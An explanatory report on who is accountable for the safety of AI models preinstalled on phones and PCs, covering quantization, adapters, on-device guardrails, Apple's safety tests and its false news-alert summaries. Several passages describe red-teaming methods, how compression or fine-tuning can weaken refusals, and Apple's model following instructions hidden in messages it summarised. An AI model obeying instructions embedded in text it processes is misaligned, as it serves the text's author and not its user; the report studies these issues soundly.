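# Who is accountable for the safety of AI models preinstalled on phones and PCs

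## What a preinstalled AI model is and who has a hand in it

A preinstalled AI model is a generative model that comes with a phone or PC, its operating system or its bundled software, and runs on the device's own chips rather than on a server. The main examples are Apple's Foundation Models on the iPhone and Mac, Microsoft's Phi Silica in Windows, and Google's Gemini Nano on Android phones and in the Chrome browser. They summarise messages, rewrite and proofread text, describe pictures and take dictation, and much of this works without an internet connection.

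The owner of the device seldom chooses the model and may not know it is there. Up to four companies are involved: one trained the model, one supplies the operating system, one branded the device, and one wrote the app that displays the model's text. If that text misleads or harms someone, it may be unclear which company should have caught the fault, which can correct it on devices already sold, and which has to pay.

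### From training to the device

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Apple (2025) describes how it trained its on-device model, which has about 3 billion weights. The model first learned from licensed and public text, partly by imitating the predictions of a larger "teacher" model. It then learned to follow instructions from worked examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback made it more likely to give answers people preferred. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them with care, is part of this later stage. Because safety training changes the weights, every copy of the weights includes its effects.

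The next obstacle is size, because 3 billion weights at 16 bits each fill 6 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most phones can spare. Storing the weights with fewer bits, called quantization, reduces this to 0.75 gigabytes at 2 bits each. The simplest scheme divides each weight *w* by a step size *s*, rounds the result to a whole number *q*, and later uses *s* × *q* in place of *w*. Two bits allow only four values of *q*, say −2, −1, 0 and 1. With a step of 0.1, the weights 0.07 and 0.12 both become 0.1, so the difference between them is lost. Apple compressed most of its model to 2 bits per weight and did the rounding during training, so that the model could adjust to it. The model's score on a test of multilingual arithmetic still fell by about 4.6 percent, while its score on a general knowledge test rose by 1.5 percent.

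Those tests measure skill, and rounding the weights may weaken refusals more than skill. *MOMAT* (2026) found that compressing a 7-billion-weight model to 4-bit weights raised the success rate of harmful requests by 4.4 percentage points on one standard set and by 3 on another. The rate did not rise for a 13-billion-weight model, which *MOMAT* attributes to larger models having more redundancy to absorb the damage. Apple's 3-billion-weight model is smaller than either and has coarser weights, but Apple trained it for compression, so the figures do not apply to it directly. By contrast, *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes strengthened refusals, and in which moderate 4-bit storage preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. Since the direction of the effect is hard to predict, a safety test of the full-size model is weak evidence about the copy on the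 phone. *Q-resafe* (2025) therefore tested a model with the same harmful prompts before and after compression.

Adapters change a model's behaviour without replacing the model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual method, a large table of weights stays fixed and the device adds to it the product of two thin tables. A table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns holds about 4.2 million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter for it holds about 131,000, roughly 3 percent as many. One base model can therefore serve many features, each with its own small adapter. Apple has used adapters both to recover quality lost in quantization and to fit the model to single features, and it included safety examples in the training data for the feature adapters.

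Extra training for a narrow task can weaken a model's safety training, even when nobody intends it. *Q-realign* (2026) traces this to a blurring of the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and offers a repair during quantization that took under 40 minutes on one graphics card for a 7-billion-weight model. Because of this risk, it matters who is allowed to add an adapter. Microsoft lets app developers load their own into Phi Silica through experimental functions. Apple gave developers a toolkit for the same purpose in 2025 but has since withdrawn the option. Support ended with version 27 of its operating systems, according to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a June 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum.

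Apps use the preinstalled model through a system service. The app sends a prompt to the service, which checks it, runs the model with any adapter the task needs, checks the output and returns the text. Apple devices do this through the Foundation Models framework, Windows through the Windows AI APIs, and Android through a service called AICore. An app developer can therefore add a summary button without having to "find, run, or optimize" a model, as Microsoft puts it. The button may not always use the same model, because Apple's framework also gives apps access to models on servers, and Android apps can switch to a cloud model when Gemini Nano is unavailable.

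### The four roles

The table follows one model on each device. A phone or PC may carry others besides.

| Role | iPhone | Samsung phone with Gemini Nano | Dell or Lenovo Copilot+ PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Apple, in collaboration with Google | Google | Microsoft |
| Operating-system supplier | Apple | Google (Android, AICore) | Microsoft |
| Device maker | Apple | Samsung | Dell or Lenovo |
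| App developer | Apple or an outside developer | Samsung, Google or an outside developer | Microsoft or an outside developer |

On the iPhone, Apple fills three of the roles and often the fourth. Google became involved recently, and Apple announced in June 2026 that it had "custom-built" its third generation of models with Google. One of these models, for the most capable devices, has 20 billion weights. It stays in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion weights at a time.

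Samsung adapts Android for its phones, but Google provides the service that connects apps to the model. Samsung's foldable phones of July 2026 were the first devices with Google's Gemini Nano 4, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Nano 4 is finally here with Samsung's latest foldables* (2026).

On Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's class of Windows computers with a fast AI chip, the company behind the model can also differ from the one named on the case. In *MS Updates Phi Silica for Copilot+ PCs*, the technology writer Tittel found a new version of Microsoft's Phi Silica model in Windows Update on a Lenovo desktop in October 2025. Microsoft sorts these updates by processor maker, not PC maker. For example, the update in Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026) is for all Copilot+ PCs with Intel chips, and Windows downloads and installs it automatically.

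### Three routes onto the device

Phi Silica is included in a Copilot+ PC's system image, the copy of Windows on the machine. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* describes the model as part of the operating system, though Microsoft updates it separately from the rest of Windows. Owners cannot remove it. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* counted nine such components in August 2026, of which owners could delete only the image generator.

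The operating system can also download a model after the sale, as Apple's does. In August 2026, before the release of iOS 27, UW–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026) told users to keep the device online while the models downloaded, and noted that switching the feature off removed them. Apple says that with version 27, the new generation of features comes automatically with the system update on eligible devices and takes up to 14 gigabytes of storage on the newest ones. Android phones download Gemini Nano through AICore. PCs without the AI chip download Phi Silica, which Microsoft offers there in preview and the owner can remove.

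The remaining way for a model to reach a device is through an update to a program. Chrome downloads Gemini Nano when a website first uses one of the browser's AI functions. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser measures the speed of the graphics processor, picks a version with about 4 or 2 billion weights, and later replaces the model or deletes it to free disk space. None of this requires the owner to do anything. After a computer scientist complained in May 2026, Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reported finding the file, over 4 gigabytes, in a hidden folder on a Mac and confirmed that Chrome never asks before downloading it.

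How a model gets onto a device largely determines who can change it later. On a single Windows laptop, Microsoft may control the language model in the operating system and Google another in the browser, while the laptop's manufacturer controls neither.

### Safeguards with and without a connection

Safeguards can be built into the model's weights, added as a separate filter, included in the design of the feature, or run on a server. In *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, an Apple safety engineer compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. When a device is offline, it loses only the server layer.

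Safety training works offline because it is part of the model. A local filter, a second, smaller program on the device, also works offline. It checks the prompt before it reaches the model and the output before it reaches the app. Apple, Microsoft and Google all include one. A filter uses memory and takes time to run, and *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) points out that one which waits for the complete answer delays the first words on the screen. The paper proposes using a "soft prompt" instead, a short sequence of trained numbers placed before the user's text that steers the model towards safe answers while using less than 1 percent more memory.

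Filters also cover only a few kinds of content. Microsoft's sorts text into violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and a false statement in calm language fits none of these categories. Protection against ordinary errors has to come from the model's accuracy or from the design of the feature, which is mostly the app developer's work. Apple's talk gives two examples of such design, both of which work offline. An app that invents bagel recipes can show an allergy warning, and an app for children's stories might offer a list of ready-made prompts instead of an empty text box.

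The operator of a cloud chatbot handles every request on its own computers, so it can apply server-side safeguards. It can watch for patterns across many users, suspend the account of someone who keeps asking for harmful material, tighten a filter for everyone within hours, and look up what the model wrote to a person who complains.

The supplier of an on-device model has no central monitoring or record of prompts and outputs, even when the device is online, because the text never leaves the device. Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note* says that no prompts or outputs are sent to Microsoft while the model runs. Google's *Gemini Nano* guide for Android developers says that AICore keeps no record of either after processing a request. This improves privacy, and the suppliers advertise it. But a person who reports a dangerous answer may have to provide evidence, such as a screenshot, because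 the supplier has no record to check. Suspending a user's account also achieves little, because the user's requests never reach a server.

Changes to filters still reach connected devices, but at very different speeds, while a device that stays offline receives no corrections. Chrome checks for a new model whenever the browser starts and for new adapters every day. On Apple's systems, a new model arrives when the owner installs a new system version, as Apple's *Foundation Models updates* describes for versions 26.4 and 27. An owner who delays the update keeps the old model and its faults.

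App developers can fill part of the gap. Microsoft advises them to count how often the filter activates, give users a way to report bad output, and build in a "kill switch" that turns the feature off. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* suggests keeping an app's instructions to the model on the developer's server, where they can be corrected quickly, with a stored copy on the device for offline use. But these are recommendations that each developer has to act on separately, and a kill switch controlled from a server cannot turn off the feature on a phone with no signal.

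### Testing, repair and compensation

Accountability for such a model comes in three kinds, which can fall on different companies. One is the duty to test before release. Apple says it assessed its 2025 models and each feature that uses them before release, using automatic grading and human evaluators from inside and outside the company. Microsoft checks Phi Silica's safety behaviour but has published no results. In its *Phi Silica platform card*, it asks those who build on the model to test their own uses before rollout. App developers also have to test again when Apple changes its model, by comparing their app's output on the old and new versions. The old version remains available for this only during the beta period.

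A company may be able to repair a preinstalled model after sale without having a duty to do so, or the reverse. Whoever controls the model's updates can repair it. An app developer who finds that the model garbles medicine doses can reword the instructions or withdraw the feature, but cannot retrain the model. Lenovo may be the first to hear a customer's complaint, but Microsoft supplies new versions of Phi Silica. The law and the company's promises to the buyer determine whether a company that can repair the model must do so, how fast, and for how many years after the sale.

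A duty to compensate arises once someone has suffered harm, and it may fall on a company that neither made the mistake nor can fix it. Suppliers' statements to developers divide responsibility in different ways. Apple tells app developers that they are "still responsible" for the experience in their apps, while Microsoft calls responsible AI a "shared commitment" with its customers. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* goes furthest, stating that developers are "solely responsible" for the safety of their use of the interface and for their app's user experience. The person who reads a false summary on a phone has usually never seen these statements, and a court need not follow them when deciding who is liable to that person.

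## Apple's on-device models, built with Google

Apple built its current generation of on-device models with Google, and the two companies have published little about who did what. This makes responsibility harder to trace on the iPhone. It should otherwise be easier to trace there than on a Samsung phone or a Dell laptop, because Apple supplies the hardware, the operating system and the model.

Apple announced this generation of models in June 2026 and shipped it with iOS 27 in September. Two of the five models run on the device. AFM 3 Core (Apple Foundation Model) has 3 billion weights and replaces the 2025 model of the same size. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion weights and stays in flash storage. It needs at least an iPhone 17 Pro, or certain iPads or Macs, according to Krause's *Apple Foundation Modelle*. Two people with iOS 27 may therefore get different text from the same app, so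 the developer has to test on both kinds of device.

Core Advanced saves memory by dividing most of its weights into blocks called experts and using only a few at a time. According to Apple, a small part of the model first processes the prompt and selects experts. The device copies these from flash storage into working memory, where they join shared experts used for every request. The model repeats the selection occasionally as it generates text. Most models of this type select experts for each word or part of a word, but copying from flash is too slow for that. Apple also fixes in advance how many weights each feature uses. The new voices and dictation use 1 billion, and other tasks may use up to 4 billion. Different features on one phone can therefore use quite different parts of the model, so a good result in dictation is weak evidence of how well the model summarises a medical letter.

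### What Google contributed

In January, Google (2026) published a joint statement with Apple about a multi-year collaboration. The companies wrote that the next generation of Apple's models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology", and that Apple had judged Google's technology the most capable foundation. By June, Apple described the models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and did not mention Gemini.

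At a press briefing that month, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, said, "The amount of Google Assistant we use is none" (MacDailyNews, *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, 2026). He said Apple used neither the models Google deploys to its own customers nor Google's app code on the phone, and did not rely on Google Search for knowledge. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, then said Apple had trained the models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models".

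The statements are compatible. Federighi's denial covers only the Gemini models that Google's customers use, so it does not rule out a version made for Apple. Subramanya was describing distillation, in which a strong model answers many prompts and a smaller one learns to give similar answers. MacRumors, in a report reproduced by MacDailyNews, understood this to be Google's contribution, rather than Apple adopting Gemini wholesale. But refinement comes late in training, so Subramanya's remark does not show what the models started from. Apple writes that all of them "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialised them, but it has not said whether that foundation included any of Google's weights.

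Outside evidence of Google's contribution is limited. Apple's licence forbids taking the software apart, so Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, watched it run on a MacBook Pro, using the system log and a trace of which files the computer read. The only part of Google's contribution that Simon could measure was the tokenizer, the table a model uses to cut text into pieces. Core Advanced has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, a Google model with published weights. This match is consistent with Apple having started from Google's weights, but also with Apple having trained a new model to imitate one of Google's, since a shared vocabulary would let the two be compared piece by piece. The training hardware does not show which happened, because Apple used Google's AI chips, cloud TPUs, but had already trained its 2024 models on them.

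Which company could have caused a fault depends on whether Apple started with Google's weights or used only Gemini's answers. In the first case, a fault on the phone might come from Google's training. In the second, Google supplied training data and Apple chose how to use it. The difference may also affect which company EU law treats as the provider.

Apple says that its own staff grade the models' quality and that the models undergo red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. It mentions no tests by Google. Apple also controls the copies on customers' devices, since it does not use Google's methods for deploying models and delivers new versions with its own system updates. It remains unknown whether Google must help if Apple traces a fault to Gemini. The joint statement does not mention testing, repair or liability.

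### Safety results from 2024 to 2026

Apple has published safety scores for only the first of its three generations of models, in its technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024). Apple assembled more than a thousand adversarial prompts (prompts written to draw out a bad answer) on harmful content, sensitive topics and factual accuracy. It removed "easy" prompts that had consistently produced harmless answers from different versions of the model. Human graders then checked each answer against Apple's safety policy, and the violation rate is the share that broke it.

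The on-device model's violation rate was 7.5 percent, compared with 13.6 to 51.3 percent for five open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion weights. Apple's server model had a rate of 6.3 percent, compared with 22.6 to 47.5 percent for larger rivals, including GPT-4. When graders compared answers in pairs, they preferred the on-device model's answer on 43 to 71 percent of the prompts, depending on the rival, and the rival's answer on 6 to 16 percent.

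The 7.5 percent rate of bad answers comes from prompts chosen to be hard, so it does not estimate how often ordinary users get a bad answer. The comparison with rivals favours Apple in one respect, because Apple wrote the policy, trained its model to follow it and then graded every model by it. Removing the easy prompts probably put Apple at a disadvantage, if "easy" meant easy for Apple's own model.

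A more serious doubt is whether Apple tested the model it shipped. Apple (2024) states in a footnote to its model comparisons that it ran its own models and the open models at 16 bits per weight. The version on phones averaged 3.7 bits. If the footnote also covers the safety test, the 7.5 percent figure is for a model that no customer received, and compression can make a model refuse more or less often. Apple did not state whether its guardrail models, the separate filters on prompts and answers, were on during the test. If they were off, the complete system on the phone may have done better than the score suggests.

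In Apple's 2024 red teaming, each tester received a category of harm and a method of attack, such as slang, emojis or persuasion, and wrote a prompt to match. If the attack failed, the tester could continue for a fixed number of turns. The tester then rated how harmful the final answer was. Apple did this for the base model and again for individual features, with testers from inside and outside the company.

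Apple found that its on-device model, when asked to summarise a message, tended to follow instructions or answer questions in the message, though its larger server model did not. To fix the problem, Apple collected many such messages, had the server model summarise them, and trained the summary adapter on the results. In a separate test, the adapter avoided amplifying sensitive content in over 99 percent of adversarial examples. That test covered offensive or distressing material, not factual errors such as the false news alerts the feature later produced. Apple conceded that summaries sometimes lost important nuance, and that its safety benchmark was limited given how much a language model can do.

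By the time of its next report, also titled *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple had rearranged its safety taxonomy, the list of content that its models should handle with care. The list went from 12 categories and 51 subcategories in 2024 to 6 categories and 58 subcategories in 2025, including slurs and hate symbols, controversial topics, and algorithmic bias. Because the taxonomy helps determine what counts as a violation, a score under the new list would not have been strictly comparable with the old 7.5 percent.

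Apple writes that it assessed the models on summarising, answering questions and brainstorming with high-risk and sensitive material, and compared them with other companies' models. It did not publish the results or name the other models, although the same report includes detailed quality comparisons with Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

The assessment of features is more interesting because people use the model through them. For each feature, Apple built test data around the risks to its users and considered how an ordinary lapse in quality could become dangerous in a sensitive app. Its quality tests followed the same approach. For a feature that turns a photo of a flyer into a calendar entry, Apple collected photos taken in different settings and at different angles, then checked whether the model extracted the right date and place. A wrong date is far more serious for a hospital appointment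 than for a concert, and testing the base model alone would not reveal that difference.

The 2025 report also shows that compression lowered the on-device model's scores, whereas Apple had earlier announced a small gain in general knowledge. On MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, the score fell from 67.8 to 64.4 after compression to 2 bits per weight. On a test of following instructions, it fell from 85.1 to 82.3. App developers rely on instructions to keep the model away from dangerous subjects, so this loss may affect safety as well as quality.

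Apple has published preference scores for the 2026 models. Graders preferred AFM 3 Core to its predecessor on 45.6 percent of text prompts, preferred the predecessor on 23.3 percent, and had no preference on about 31 percent. They judged instruction following, truthfulness and presentation. Truthfulness is somewhat related to safety, but a preference score only ranks two answers. It doesn't measure how often either model's answers were harmful, and an answer can be preferred even when both are bad.

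Published results for Core Advanced are even more limited. Listeners rated its voices at 4.15 out of 5, against 3.87 for Apple's existing system, and graders preferred its dictation by 44.7 to 17.6 percent. Apple's June post contains no score for the text the model writes, although apps can use the model to summarise and rewrite.

The post describes safety training in many languages, guardrail models for particular languages, and red teaming with help from native speakers. Apple states that its latest models "show significant progress" in keeping to its principles, but gives no figure. It also warns that all the evaluations reflect the models at that stage of development, and that it would keep improving them during the beta period. The models that reached customers in September may therefore differ from the ones Apple measured.

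Apple promised updated evaluations in a technical report "later this summer". It had published its two earlier reports on 29 July 2024 and 17 July 2025 (Apple, 2025), but no report on the third generation seems to have appeared by early December 2026. When Simon looked in October, Apple had also not published a model card for Core Advanced, the page where a developer normally describes a model. Apple's latest published safety score for an on-device model is therefore two generations old. Outside tests, such as CyCraft's *A First Look*, became practical only when Apple opened the model to app developers in 2025.

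### A request's path through the guardrails

Apple lets apps use its on-device model through the Foundation Models framework. MacRumors' *Apple Announces Foundation Models Framework for Developers to Leverage AI* (2025) gives the example of an education app that makes quizzes from a student's notes. Such an app works offline and costs its developer nothing per request. The framework applies Apple's guardrails by default, so even a small developer with no safety staff starts with some protection.

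Suppose a student asks this app for a quiz on a history chapter. The framework first checks the input, which includes the developer's standing instructions and the student's text. It also checks calls to tools, which are functions the model can use to fetch information from the app. Guardrail models do this checking, and Apple extended their training with examples in individual languages so that they would not depend on English alone. On the Mac that Simon examined, the filters ran in a separate process containing two models of 300 million weights each, a general safety classifier and a guard for images. They took up 0.7 of the whole system's 2.0 gibibytes of memory after a long request.

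If content triggers the filter, the app receives an error instead of a quiz. The developer has to decide what the student sees, such as an explanation, a request to rephrase or an empty screen.

If the input passes, the main model writes the quiz, and its safety training influences what it writes. In 2024, over a tenth of the data Apple used for this stage of training was adversarial or concerned safety or sensitive topics. The framework can also force the answer into a format the app specifies, such as a question, four options and the number of the correct one. Apple calls this guided generation. It guarantees that the app receives a number between one and four, but that number may still be for the wrong option.

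Finally, the framework checks the output, in case a harmless-looking prompt has produced a harmful answer. The system log on Simon's Mac also contained references to a text sanitizer and a list of forbidden output tokens, but no details of how Apple uses them.

When Apple discovers a problem after release, it may add terms to an overrides list for special treatment while it works on a correction for the next version of the model. A slur on the list might trigger a warning in the writing tools or stop the phone from generating a custom emoji. Adding a term is quicker than retraining, but it suits faults that involve a recognisable word. If a model confuses two drug names in fluent prose, there is no single term to add.

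| Safeguard | Without a connection | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Works | Apple retrains the model and ships it with a new system version |
| Apple's feature adapters | Work | Apple retrains them when the base model or the training data changes |
| Guardrail models | Work | Apple updates them; Simon infers that it can do so without replacing the main model |
| Overrides list | Not disclosed | Apple adds terms between model versions |
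| The app's instructions and design | Work from the copy on the device | The app developer updates the app or a copy on a server |

Apple writes that it monitors its features "with the help of submitted user feedback". These reports matter a great deal for an on-device model because it sends no prompts back. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee asked developers to send prompts that had wrongly triggered the filter, because they could expose blind spots in Apple's evaluations. Harmless text that gets blocked is probably reported more often than harmful answers that get through, since a developer whose text is blocked sees an error and has a reason to complain. A harmful answer produces no error, and perhaps only one user sees it.

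### How far an app developer can relax them

False alarms are a problem for developers. A news app, for example, has to summarise reports of murders, which a filter that reacts to violent words may reject. In another forum thread, *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, Apple's Ziqiao Chen advised a developer to remove sensitive words from the prompt or, if the prompt was short, to add detail. Removing words is impractical for an app that summarises other people's writing.

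Apple therefore offers a looser setting called permissive content transformations. The reasoning resembles a distinction in Apple's 2024 report between features that work as tools on text the user already has and features that generate new content beyond what the user asked for. The first kind can accept a wider range of content, since summarising a violent article, for example, is less likely to do harm than inventing a violent story.

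Apple's staff warn developers that relaxing the guardrails is appropriate only in some cases, and that the model may still refuse because its safety training remains. The relaxed setting applies only to plain text answers. In August 2026, the developer of a sports app asked in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* for a way to use it with guided generation, because the normal filter was blocking a harmless sporting name. One workaround the developer proposed was to have the model output only an identification number, which the app would replace with the player's details.

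A developer can therefore weaken the filter for one kind of output but cannot alter the model itself. Since Apple withdrew developers' own adapters with version 27, it has been the only company that changes the model's weights on a customer's iPhone. This makes faults in the model's own behaviour easier to attribute, because Apple can no longer blame an app developer's adapter.

Attribution has also become harder. According to Apple's *Foundation Models framework*, developers can now use the same programming interface for server models from other companies, including Claude and Gemini. A single button in an app might use Claude when the phone is online and Apple's model when it is offline. A user's screenshot of a bad answer would not be enough to identify the model that produced it unless the app labels its answers or keeps a record.

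### The terms that developers and users accept

The remaining controls are contractual. Under Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*, any developer who uses the framework agrees to follow Apple's Acceptable Use Requirements and to "maintain reasonable guardrails" in support of them. This duty applies even with Apple's built-in filter, so the quiz app may need its own measures, such as a teacher's review of the questions or a way to report a wrong answer. The clause does not define "reasonable", so a developer cannot tell from it whether the built-in filter plus a report button would be enough.

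In the same clause, Apple required developers to keep their adapters compatible with the current model and warned that an app might otherwise stop working with the operating system. Apple's enterprise agreement (2025) defined an adapter as serving a purpose permitted by the Acceptable Use Requirements, so the limits on use also applied to retraining the model. Apple revised its developer terms again in June 2026. AppleMagazine reported that the new agreement has a separate subsection on AI and machine learning, with updated requirements for the framework and for access to Apple's models.

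Apple's guide for developers also lists basic arithmetic, code and logical reasoning as "capabilities to avoid", Simon reports. In 2025 Apple wrote that the on-device model was not designed as a chatbot for general knowledge. A developer who builds a dose calculator on the model has ignored a published warning that the patient using the calculator has probably never read.

In macOS 27, Apple added a command called `fm` that lets anyone with a suitable Mac query the model without an ordinary app. A related command, `fm serve`, makes the model available to other programs on the same computer. Apple's legal notice bars programmatic use of its models "except as expressly permitted". In August 2026 a developer asked, in *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, whether an app for the public could rely on `fm serve`. The question matters because two apps could run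 the same model on the same Mac while their developers worked under different terms.

Users also accept the Apple Intelligence Usage Terms, which apply to Siri AI, the intelligent features in apps and other functions that Apple's models power. The terms include age restrictions and enforcement provisions, but Apple has few ways to detect a breach when the model runs on the device.

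## False news alerts from Apple's notification summaries

Apple's on-device model also writes text without a prompt from the user. When several alerts from one app are waiting, an iPhone can merge them into a short summary on the lock screen. In late 2024 and early 2025, some of these summaries contained false news, which the phone displayed under the names of the BBC, the New York Times and other publishers. Apple withdrew the feature for news apps in January 2025 and brought it back that September with new warnings.

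### From the first complaint to the suspension

Apple began releasing its AI features in the UK on 11 December 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*. That same week, some readers saw an alert marked "BBC News" that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione had not shot himself. Police had arrested him over the killing of US health insurance executive Brian Thompson. The rest of the alert, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*.

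A similar error had already been reported in the United States. On 21 November, a summary of three New York Times alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested", although the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A journalist at ProPublica, an investigative news site, pointed out the error on social media. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot.

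By 19 December, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) had urged Apple to disable the feature, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). Apple left it on, and on 3 January 2025 a summary falsely reported that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, hours before the final. Later that day, another summary gave some users of the BBC Sport app false news about the tennis player Rafael Nadal. A BBC spokesperson called on Apple to fix the problem urgently, according to BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*.

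Apple first responded to the BBC's concerns on 6 January, more than three weeks after the first complaint. It pointed out that the summaries were optional and still in beta, and promised an update that would make it clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text. RSF objected that this "just transfers the responsibility to users", as BBC News' *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* reported. The objection has some force, because readers have to open the original alerts to discover an error, and the summaries are meant to save them that effort.

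Ten days later Apple changed course and released a test version of iOS 18.3 that switched off summaries for all news and entertainment apps. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* gives the date as 16 January. The public version followed later that month. The last error before the decision involved the Washington Post, whose technology columnist publicised it, according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Summaries continued for other apps, now in italics, and 9to5Mac reported that owners could turn them off for an app from a notification.

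Readers and journalists, not Apple, brought these errors to public attention. Apple's software had a button for reporting bad summaries, but Apple did not disclose how many reports it received. The BBC could not fix the summaries itself because its app had not called the model, so it had no prompt to change. An article in the AI Incident Database described the BBC's lack of control over how iOS rewrote its alerts as "a nightmare". Owners could turn summaries off on their own phones, but only Apple could turn them off for every BBC reader. It did so through a system update, so phones that stayed on iOS 18.2 presumably kept summarising the news.

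### How a true headline became a false alert

The phone gathers the waiting alerts from one app, and the model shortens each story to a few words and joins the results with semicolons. The phone then displays this summary with the app's name and icon. Most of the errors arose when the model shortened the stories.

| Publisher | Original story or headline | Summary on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | A court issued an arrest warrant for Netanyahu | "Netanyahu arrested" |
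| BBC News | Mangione had an "angry outburst" outside court | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" |
| BBC News | Littler won his semi-final | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" |
| BBC Sport | The openly gay Brazilian player Joao Lucas Reis da Silva and his effect on tennis | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" |
| Telegraph | "Blow to Starmer as supermarket giant backs farmers over inheritance tax raid" | "Starmer backs farmers over inheritance tax raid" |

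A headline has few spare words, so shortening it further easily removes one that matters. The clearest case is the Telegraph example, from a Sky News report carried by Classic FM. Deleting "Blow to" and "as supermarket giant" produces the exact false summary, in which the British prime minister appears to have reversed his tax policy. The Netanyahu summary omitted the warrant, and the Littler summary the stage of the tournament.

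Other errors came from misreading. The BBC's original alert called Mangione a "CEO shooting suspect", which the model apparently misread as saying that he had shot himself. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* says that a summary reported the death of the comedian Nikki Glaser after a headline said she had "killed" as host of the Golden Globes, meaning that she was very funny. The Nadal error is harder to explain, since the model attached the wrong name to the story and called a Spanish player Brazilian.

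Merging the alerts makes such errors harder to find. Each phone combines whichever alerts are waiting on it, so the BBC thought most people's summaries were probably unique. A publisher cannot check the summaries in advance and depends on readers to send screenshots afterwards. A false clause is also more believable when it appears beside accurate ones.

Apple's guardrails screen for harmful content, so a false sentence about a darts champion would get past them. The Mangione summary does mention violence, but a filter strict enough to block it would also block accurate reports of Thompson's killing. To catch such errors, a program would have to check each claim in the summary against the original alerts.

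Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI, told the BBC that companies had no systematic way to guarantee that a model never invents things, "apart from human oversight". Willison (2024) likewise argued in a blog post, *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, that it was irresponsible to leave headline summaries to a model without human review. But an editor cannot review a summary that a phone generates privately when an alert arrives, so for this feature Willison's standard would mean leaving the publisher's headline unchanged.

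### The return of news summaries

Apple restored the feature in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and released it to the public in September. During setup, owners could accept or refuse summaries separately for news and entertainment apps, communication and social apps, and all other apps. Anyone who chose news saw a red warning that summarising could "change the meaning of the original headlines", according to Ars Technica, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*.

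News summaries also gained a permanent line reading "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", while summaries from other kinds of apps had only the italics. The first summary from a news app came with two buttons, one to continue and one to turn the feature off, according to 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) noted that users could still report a bad summary to Apple. The coverage describes these choices for the phone's owner but mentions none for publishers.

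Apple said that it had improved the summaries but published no error rate from before or after the suspension, so outsiders have to rely on impressions. During testing, heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* described news summaries that ranged from funny to confusing. About a month after the public release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* found no reports of a new controversy. Its writer had noticed roughly one wrong summary a week under iOS 18 and could not recall any under iOS 26. That is one person's memory, and the lack of reports may reflect people no longer sharing errors once they stopped being news.

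In iOS 27, owners turn summaries on in the settings and then choose which apps to include, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. The guide mentions neither the red warning nor the special line for news, so it is unclear whether Apple kept them. iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to news summaries, but it does list a related feature that combines alerts from several household devices into one notification. An error in such a notification could misinform owners about events at home, such as someone at the front door.

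### Bias in summaries of other messages

The suspension did not affect summaries of emails and private messages, where errors are less likely to become public. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates the effects of algorithms, used the Foundation Models framework to test Apple's model on such texts and published the results in *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026).

In one experiment, researchers wrote 200 short news stories, each in four versions that differed only in the main character's ethnicity. The model summarised every version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. The summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity 53 percent of the time when the character was white, 64 percent when Black, 86 percent when Hispanic and 89 percent when Asian, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. Because the versions were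 otherwise identical, other details in the stories cannot explain the gap.

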